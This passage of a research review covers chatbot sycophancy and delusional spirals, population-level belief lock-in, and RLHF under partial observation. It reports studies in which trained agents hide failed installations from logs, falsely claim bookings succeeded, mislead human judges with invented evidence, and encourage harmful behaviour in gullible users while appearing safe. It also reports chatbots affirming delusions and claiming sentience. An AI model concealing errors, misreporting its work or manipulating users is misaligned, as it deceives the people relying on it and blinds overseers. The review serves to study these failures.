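The average belief therefore stays the same, however long the conversations go on. Each person still becomes more certain, because the examples keep fitting what she has been saying. If people start by giving the truth a 30% chance, and the hypotheses predict different examples, about 30% of them will end up convinced of the truth and the other 70% convinced of something false.

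They then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
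|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised and validated the participant | 11.8% | not stated |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Followed its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has learned almost nothing, but feels more certain. A random sequence such as 20-4-10 would have ruled out the guess. People shown random sequences still failed to find the rule 70% of the time, but their confidence fell sharply, so they were less likely to be confident in a wrong answer.

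The most direct test of whether confirming examples impede discovery was a planned comparison between people who got sequences that fitted their guess and people who got sequences that contradicted it. The first group found the rule less often, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.143$). People who used the default chatbot did significantly worse than those whose chatbot contradicted their guesses, though only on a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$). They also did worse than people who got random sequences. That difference was much clearer ($p < 0.001$), but Batista and Griffiths had not planned the comparison.

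They also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one instructed to confirm guesses. But their test for discovery counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default chatbot's success rate. Flattery may have had little to do with the result, since the group that received praise found the rule more often than the default group did. A chatbot that has just seen 2-4-6 may offer 8-10-12 because it is the obvious next example.

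### How the two models fit together

In one paper's model, average belief doesn't change, while in the other's, up to half of users spiral into believing a falsehood. These results are compatible because when Chandra and colleagues' fully sycophantic, fabricating chatbot convinces half its users of the truth and half of the falsehood, average belief is still 50%, where it began.

The bots differ in how strongly they agree with the user. If a naive user is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, one more alarming message takes her to 69%, and a reassuring one takes her back to 50%. The table shows how likely each bot is to tell her something alarming.

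| | Chance of an alarming message | Her average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 57.7% |
| Factual and fully sycophantic | 44.8% | 58.6% |
| Batista and Griffiths's bot | 52% | 60% |
| Fabricating and fully sycophantic | 60% | 61.5% |

Batista and Griffiths's bot produces examples at the rate the user's view predicts, so even when she expresses the false view, 40% of them are reassuring. The fabricator's examples always agree with her. With the factual bot, some of the truth reaches users, and the average user moves towards it while an unlucky minority spirals. A developer who measured only average accuracy could see an improvement and miss the people who had become certain of something false.

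### Sycophantic advice in short conversations

In both models, sycophancy pushes people who voice opposite views further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans across 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

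The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people's decisions together less, but it still didn't drive them further apart than no chat at all ($p = 0.34$).

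Their explanation is that people learned something useful. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Decisions also converged more when the chatbot gave a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Users may also expect some sycophancy and allow for it, as the informed user does. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

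These results are good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic advice makes people more extreme. They are weaker evidence about spirals, because a typical conversation contained four or five chatbot replies. In Chandra and colleagues' model, five messages that all pointed the same way would take an undecided user only to 88% confidence.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports two more user studies, which compared chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. The chatbots did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions ($p = 0.671$) or in the average change in confidence ($p = 0.298$). They did differ significantly once the researchers took the direction of the opinion changes into account. Participants also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful than the others, so a company that removed sycophancy might annoy its customers.

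### Other sources, forgetting and vulnerability

The user in these models hears about the question only from the bot. If she also comes across one impartial fact elsewhere for every message from a factual, fully sycophantic bot, the point at which her average drift turns towards the falsehood rises from 71% to 92%. With two outside facts per message, her average drift is always towards the truth. Newspapers, friends and doctors could therefore do a lot to protect her, as long as she keeps listening to them.

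*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that friends and family can offset the effects of an agreeable chatbot by pushing back, but finds that repeated conversations with such a chatbot changed how people approached those relationships.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, add other people to a mathematical model of spiralling. Everyone in a network talks to a chatbot, and their neighbours influence them too. A few well-connected "teachers" gradually learn the truth and ignore pressure to conform, and in simulations they can bring the whole network out of a shared delusion. If the teachers also start out deluded, a few who learn quickly do better than many who learn slowly. The result depends on the teachers being immune to everyone else's opinion, and such people may be hard to find.

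The models also leave out forgetting. In Chandra and colleagues' version, the user gives a message from the first round as much weight in the last round as she did when she received it. If the logarithm of her odds instead shrank by more than about 9% between messages, even a bot that always agreed could never make her 99% sure. Forgetting that much between messages is plausible for someone who asks a question once a week, but not for someone who exchanges hundreds of messages in a day.

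Some people are probably more susceptible to these loops than others. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the strength of the loop as how much the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes flattery. If this product is below a threshold set by her scepticism, she reasons normally. Above the threshold, two self-sustaining beliefs appear, and she can get stuck in the wrong one. The same chatbot could therefore be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. That seems realistic, although nobody has measured these quantities in real users.

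### What the chat logs contain

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. They mention that the accountant and another man kept spiralling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, so awareness may protect real people less than it protects the informed user in the model.

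The most detailed evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

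More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained a marker of sycophancy, but the markers included summarising what the user had just said, which a good listener also does. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how common the same behaviour is in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from their sample how often chatbot use leads to delusions. Most of the chats with a known model used GPT-4o, which is now an old system.

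In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied who was influencing whom by fitting a statistical model to logs from 19 people in the same research project. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, by an amount that fades with every turn. The model estimates four such influences separately.

| Influence | Turns until half of it fades | Average contribution to the log-odds |
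|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on her own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded fast. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence on it, a contribution of 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. By contrast, the bot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no memory and supports whatever view the user has just voiced, including doubt. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages might keep defending the delusion, which would make the loop harder to leave.

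The statistical model fit the logs significantly worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was removed, which suggests that influence ran in both directions. This doesn't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. The method tests whether one party's messages help to predict the other's, and a shared topic could produce the same pattern. The labelling might also have contributed to the pattern, because the language model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled. An experiment would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions in people for research would be unethical.

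### Loops that run through many users

Developers train new models partly on what people write, and people's writing increasingly reflects what earlier models told them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

In the formal model, one AI and $N-1$ users estimate some quantity. Each user keeps making her own noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each user a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user then gives the AI's answer a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users mistakenly treat that answer as independent evidence, even though it already contains their views.

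Suppose every user holds her view with one unit of confidence. The AI collects $(N-1)\lambda_1$ units, and each user gets back

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this quantity is greater than 1, the echo is stronger than the confidence that produced it, so it grows with each cycle. It eventually outweighs any new measurements, and early errors become permanent. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to exceed this threshold. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone learns the truth below the threshold and nobody does above it.

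The proof shows only that the final estimate won't be exactly right, and it could still be close. The threshold also depends on how the AI weights its users' views. If it gives each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, so that all of them together count as much as one person, the expression reduces to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires users to trust the AI's view more than their own.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They found that the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version. When they followed heavy users individually, diversity fell on all six of their measures, though only two of the declines were statistically significant.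 They describe this evidence as preliminary. The range of concepts may also have narrowed because people started using the chatbot for different things, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

Chatbots can distort a population's beliefs without anyone becoming overconfident. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI, $a$, which learns from the population:

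$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\,m(t)$$

Here $m(t)$ is a weighted average of what people currently believe, and a low $\rho$ means that the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the outcome is judged by how far the consensus is from the average of what people originally observed. An AI that updates quickly copies current opinion, in which a large, close-knit group may already count for too much, and feeds it back to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if updating is too fast, no reasonable range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across different kinds of society. With slower updating, such a range exists. In every case Acemoglu and colleagues consider, it helps to have separate AIs that each learn from a local community or a single topic, because an error in one doesn't spread to the rest.

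Someone could also use such dynamics deliberately. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) added 80 coordinated AI agents to a discussion among 200 simulated people. When they withdrew the agents after 10 rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them, but after 30 rounds, a shift of 5.5 percentage points remained at the end of the simulation. Simulated people tend to be easier to persuade than real people.

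Real people follow an AI less closely than many of these models assume. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) examines how many users respond to the same AI verdict on whether a news story is credible. Ideal Bayesians who knew how accurate they and the AI were would all have adopted the verdict, but the real users followed it only some of the time and rarely all agreed. Such independence slows any feedback loop, but in Qiu and colleagues' model it is not enough by itself, because a million users who each give the AI little weight can still push the total past the threshold.

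## Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, judges' preferences depend on what they believe the model did, and they often see only part of what it did. Suppose the household robot breaks a plate on each of two evenings. On the first it leaves the pieces on the counter, and on the second it buries them at the bottom of the bin. If the owner compares the two evenings, she will probably prefer the second, because nothing seems to have gone wrong, and a robot trained on her comparisons will learn to hide what it breaks.

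*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It shows what kinds of bad behaviour such training produces, and how much of it a better model of the judge's beliefs could fix.

### How the judge's beliefs enter the reward

The usual theory of RLHF assumes that a judge compares two complete sequences of states, $\vec{s}$ and $\vec{s}'$, and is Boltzmann-rational about their returns:

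$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}'))}}$$

Every difference in return gives a different probability. With enough comparisons, a developer can therefore infer the return function $G$ from the judge's choices, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

The judge in the model of Lang and colleagues doesn't see the states. She sees observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced them. She then prefers whichever observations have the higher expected return under that belief. The return as it appears to her is

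$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))\; G(\vec{s}')$$

Two sequences that look the same to her have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, even if different things happened in them. For example, an evening with a broken plate in the bin gets the same value as an evening with no broken plate.

Standard RLHF assumes the judge saw everything, so it infers $G_{\text{obs}}$ from her choices instead of $G$. Training then favours the policy $\pi$ with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, over the one with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$. The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons and that a given state always produces the same observation. The judge may arrive at $B$ in any way, not necessarily by Bayes' rule. DPO also favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, even though it fits no separate reward model.

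A judge who knew the agent's policy and how its environment works, and who followed Bayes' rule, would avoid the problem because $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. She would still misjudge individual sequences, but her errors would average to zero. However, her model of the agent would have to stay perfect as training changed the agent.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can overestimate or underestimate what the agent achieved. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

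$$E^{+}(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^{-}(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

A bar over either symbol means its average under a policy. They then define two faults that a policy can have in comparison with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy raises the average overestimation error $\bar{E}^{+}$ and also raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the judge overestimates it more.
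- **Overjustification**: the policy lowers the average underestimation error $\bar{E}^{-}$ but also lowers $J$. The judge underestimates it less, but the true return is worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar fault, because informing people is usually good. The paper's example is a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how hard they worked, the adviser is better informed, but the project suffers.

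The main theorem concerns a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and a policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. If observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^{+} - E^{-}$ is simply $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because only one of the errors can be above zero. Averaging over a policy gives

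$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Writing this out for both policies and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\big[\bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^{+}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^{-}(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is actually worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If overestimation has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if underestimation has fallen, it shows overjustification.

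The theorem holds, but its definitions require less than their names imply. Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive, unlike some causal definitions of deception. A policy can also count as overjustifying without justifying anything. For example, if the best policy does useful work that the judge underestimates, a policy that does no work can lower both the underestimation and the true return.

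### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge sees only a log. The agent can attempt the installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

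Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1. Successfully installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 if the error appears in the log and $-4 - r$ if the agent hides it, where $r$ measures how much the judge minds the concealment.

The difficulty is a log that reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. If the judge gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_H$, the quiet log appears to be worth

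$$(1 - p_H)\cdot 1 + p_H\,(-4 - r) = 1 - p_H\,(5 + r)$$

A failure that shows in the log appears to be worth exactly −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, RLHF rewards concealment unless the judge is more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. The threshold is lower if she minds concealment more, and with $r = 5$ it is 50%.

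Suppose that the installation works half the time, $r = 1$ and the judge thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. The average returns are then:

| | True return | Return as it appears to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although a policy that logs them is better. The judge overestimates the value of the error-hiding policy by 1.5 on average, so its behaviour is an example of deceptive inflation.

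Once the agent has learned to hide errors, a quiet log always means a hidden failure. A judge who knew this would value a quiet log at −5, below the −4 of a logged failure, and training on her new comparisons would teach the agent to log its errors again. But she can't learn this from the logs, because a quiet log looks the same as it did before training.

Making the judge more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that quiet logs hide failures. Stopping after the drivers is now the best policy, with a return of 1, but it produces a quiet log, so the judge estimates its return at −4.4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation openly, which has an average return of −2.5 that the judge estimates correctly. The agent loses 3.5 on average to avoid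 being wrongly suspected of hiding a failure.

Standard RLHF can't find the best policy in this environment if the chance of success is above zero but below a third, whatever the judge believes about quiet logs. A hidden attempt always looks better to the judge than stopping, because it leaves the same log if it fails and an impressive one if it works.

A second example has the opposite kind of logging. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may go on to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, only failures appear in the log. A success adds 5 to the return and a failure subtracts 1. The agent can also ask for a detailed log that records successes, but the judge finds it tiresome, which subtracts 1 if the installation works. When installation works half the time, installing with the default log is the best choice, but it never looks best to the judge,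 because a success leaves the same log as doing nothing and a failure is visible.

Under RLHF, the agent instead learns one of two behaviours, depending on how likely the judge thinks it is that a quiet log means success. If she puts the chance above 30%, the agent learns to stop after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If she puts it lower, the agent learns to produce the tiresome log.

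Lang and colleagues ran both examples in simulation, varying the judge's beliefs and the size of the penalty. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formulas predict, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four settings. These results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about people, because the simulated judge followed the model's assumptions exactly.

### What a correct belief model would repair

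A more careful judge can't always solve the problem by answering differently. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between three actions, and no set of answers from the judge leads RLHF to pick the best one. The best action usually looks identical to a second, worse action, but it occasionally ends in the same state as the third. If the judge's answers favour the appearance that the first two share, RLHF picks the second action, because it always produces that appearance. If her answers favour the third action, RLHF picks that instead.

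A developer who knew $B$ could instead change the learning algorithm to treat each preference as being about what the judge believed had happened. If a judge approved of a quiet log, for example, the algorithm would credit her approval partly to stopping and partly to a hidden failure, in proportion to how likely she thought each was.

Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much this would reveal. Even with unlimited comparisons, a candidate return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the judge's choices as well as the true one whenever

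$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a harmless constant and $G'$ is a change in the returns that doesn't affect her feedback. $G'$ is in $\ker \mathbf{B}$, so it averages to zero under her beliefs whatever she observes, and it is also in $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$, so some assignment of rewards to individual states would produce it. The set of all these changes is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, a correct belief model is enough to recover what the judge wants.

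In the CUDA example, the judge's feedback leaves a dangerous ambiguity about the reward. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her feedback depends only on the average value of those two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely. An algorithm could then add 1 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 1 from the reward for ordinary success, and the changed rewards would predict all her choices just as well. With a 50% chance of success, the policy of hiding errors would then score 3.5 and the honest policy 3.

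The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a quiet log could mean either a silent success or no attempt. The judge's ratings of other logs, which can each mean only one thing, show how much she values stopping after Python. The algorithm can subtract its contribution from her rating of the quiet log to find the value she places on a silent success.

Experiments compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the judge's beliefs. "Trust" in the table is the probability the judge assigns to NumPy being installed when the log is quiet.

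| | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, $p_H = 0.5$ | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, $p_H = 0.9$ | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.9 | Install with default log | Stop | Install with default log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Install with default log | Install with detailed log | Install with default log |

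The belief model led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute one of these successes, in the second CUDA case, to luck, because the feedback there was also ambiguous. The theory guarantees success in the other two, the NumPy cases.

Nobody will know a real judge's beliefs exactly, but a further theorem limits the effect of small errors. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred returns is at most a fixed multiple of it. The multiple depends on the environment and the judge, and it can be large if her beliefs only just distinguish the possibilities, so the guarantee is weaker in nearly ambiguous cases.

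When there is ambiguity, using a correct belief model can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. An algorithm would need some further way to select the safe ones, and finding one remains an open problem. A developer could also reduce the ambiguity by collecting a few evaluations in which the judge sees everything, or by letting the judge question the agent about what it did, provided it answers truthfully.

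### Belief models broad enough to cover the true one

In these examples, a belief assigns a probability to every sequence of events that fits the log. That works when only three or four sequences fit, but no one could write down all the probabilities for a week of an agent's work, and a person reviewing that work wouldn't have a belief in this form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, which are general properties such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw.

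Each feature $\omega$ has a true strength $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ in what actually happened, $\xi$. It also has a strength $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ that the judge believes it to have after observing $o$. If she cares about the feature to the degree $R(\omega)$, the true return and her rating are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega), \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega)$$

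The same values $R$ appear in both sums, so a developer who knows $\epsilon$ can work out $R$ from the ratings and then apply it to what really happened. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Judges watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. A system that knew what the judges believed would learn from their approval that grasping the ball is good.

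Ambiguity remains if the judge never believes that some important feature is present. In another of their examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code, believing that none has a security flaw, though one does. Her ratings therefore don't show how much she minds security flaws, and even a return function that rewards such flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves this. Suppose she rates the code with the unnoticed flaw at 4 because it works, and rates the new piece, which also works but has a flaw she notices, at −6. If her beliefs about the two are otherwise the same, she values a flaw at −10. A system that models her beliefs correctly can work out from the two ratings that the first piece should also have scored −6, even though her rating of it was mistaken.

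This still requires the developer to know which features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by defining when one belief model covers another: for any values a person might have in the narrower model, there are values in the broader one that produce the same true returns and the same ratings. They prove that the broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if the broader model has no ambiguity, any values that fit the ratings also give the correct returns, so the developer doesn't need to know which features the person was using. Adding features makes covering more likely, but the developer then usually needs more varied feedback to determine the value of each one.

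They also show that covering is guaranteed if a single linear map translates the broader model's features into the judge's own, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. This suggested building such a model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. Research on sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts in a language model's internal activity, suggests that roughly linear translations into human concepts exist. One adapted foundation model could supply features of what the agent did, and another could supply features of what the judge would believe from the part she saw. The developer would fit values that predict her ratings from the believed features, then use those values to score the actual features.

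The proposal is theoretical, and it depends heavily on an accurate model of the judge's beliefs. Suppose the foundation model represents the reviewer as having seen the flaw she missed. Her approval would then count as evidence that she doesn't mind security flaws. Language models are fairly good at inferring what a character in a short story believes, but poor at predicting how real people's beliefs change, so such mistakes seem likely. Covering also fails if the foundation model doesn't represent something the reviewer cares about, and her ratings might not reveal the omission.

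### Evidence from trained language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could teach a language model to convince people without making it more accurate. Their models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could consult the story or run the program on their own test cases.

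The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbots, or a specialised one, based on judgements of similar answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how the judges' verdicts changed after RLHF. The last column covers only tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training.

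| | Approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The trained question-answering models invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, even when they were wrong. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds against 540), so their extra mistakes don't seem to come from less effort.

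Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the original code and reports that it cut each story to a small fragment before giving it to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the fragment didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Each trained model also gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

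Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Because it didn't fall as the reward rose, they conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared. Looking for a fall in accuracy is a stricter test than the original claim requires, since Wen and colleagues said only that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

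The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is often true, but most developers wouldn't deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and none of the human judging. They also found that the software cut off about a third of the programming problems, which could have affected the results for programs. The human judgements still show that training a model against a reward that can't check the truth can make it better at misleading people. But those judgements are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model and the language model both have the information they need.

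The two experiments fit the theory fairly well. A reward model without access to the story is like a judge who observes almost nothing relevant, and training against it improved the arguments but not the answers. When the reward model had the story, the model being trained could get more reward by answering correctly.

Another experiment comes closer to the installation example, because the user can't see the agent's actions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval or disapproval from simulated users. The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user didn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After several rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded,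 to carry on as if it had never tried, or to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Falsely claiming success is a clear case of deceptive inflation. Discouraging the trip is harder to classify, because the user may stop wanting a booking without forming any false belief about it.

Some users are easier than others to win over by harmful means, and a model can learn to exploit this during training. In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made a small share of the simulated users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them approve when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others suitable advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily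 miss this.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples throughout training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The filter also judges conversations with incomplete information, so training can favour behaviour it doesn't detect.

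All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the designers chose situations where they expected dishonesty to be rewarded. The results therefore show that training can produce dishonest strategies, but not how common they are in products. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on the booking study, say that incentives to mislead have had real effects in production systems trained on user feedback. They caution that user feedback differs from feedback by paid judges, who may have more time and information.

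The customer-service agents described earlier also made false claims of success, but seldom where the customer's side could check the facts. Nobody has traced those claims to the agents' training, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had rewarded claims of success that the judges couldn't check.

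## When a helpful assistant leaves a person less informed

RLHF can reward an agent for hiding its failures, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants sometimes has reason to hide things from her. The paper describes three situations in which the assistant's best action for her involves showing her less.

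Their model, the partially observable assistance game, has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who act in the same world and receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ is the human's preferences, which only she knows. Each player receives separate observations and chooses actions based on them. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return. Earlier analyses of assistance games assumed that both players saw everything.

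An assistant that shares the human's reward gains nothing by looking good. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment gives an average reward of −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful install, and the average reward is 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the RLHF agent that learned to suppress them.

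Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person's observations always determine what the assistant has observed, some optimal policy pair never requires the assistant to reduce what the person sees.

### What counts as less information

This result needs an exact definition of "less". One signal is at most as informative as another if someone who had the second could produce the first from it, using random noise if necessary, without knowing the true state. Economists call this garbling. If $P(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the original observations in state $s$, and $\hat P(\cdot \mid s)$ those of the garbled ones, there must be one random procedure $F$ that works in every state:

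$$X \sim P(\cdot \mid s) \;\Rightarrow\; F(X) \sim \hat P(\cdot \mid s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

Suppose a sensor that is right 90% of the time tells the owner whether the robot has moved the plates. If she rolls an eight-sided die and reverses the reading whenever she gets a 1, the result is right 80% of the time. A sensor with 80% accuracy is therefore less informative than hers.

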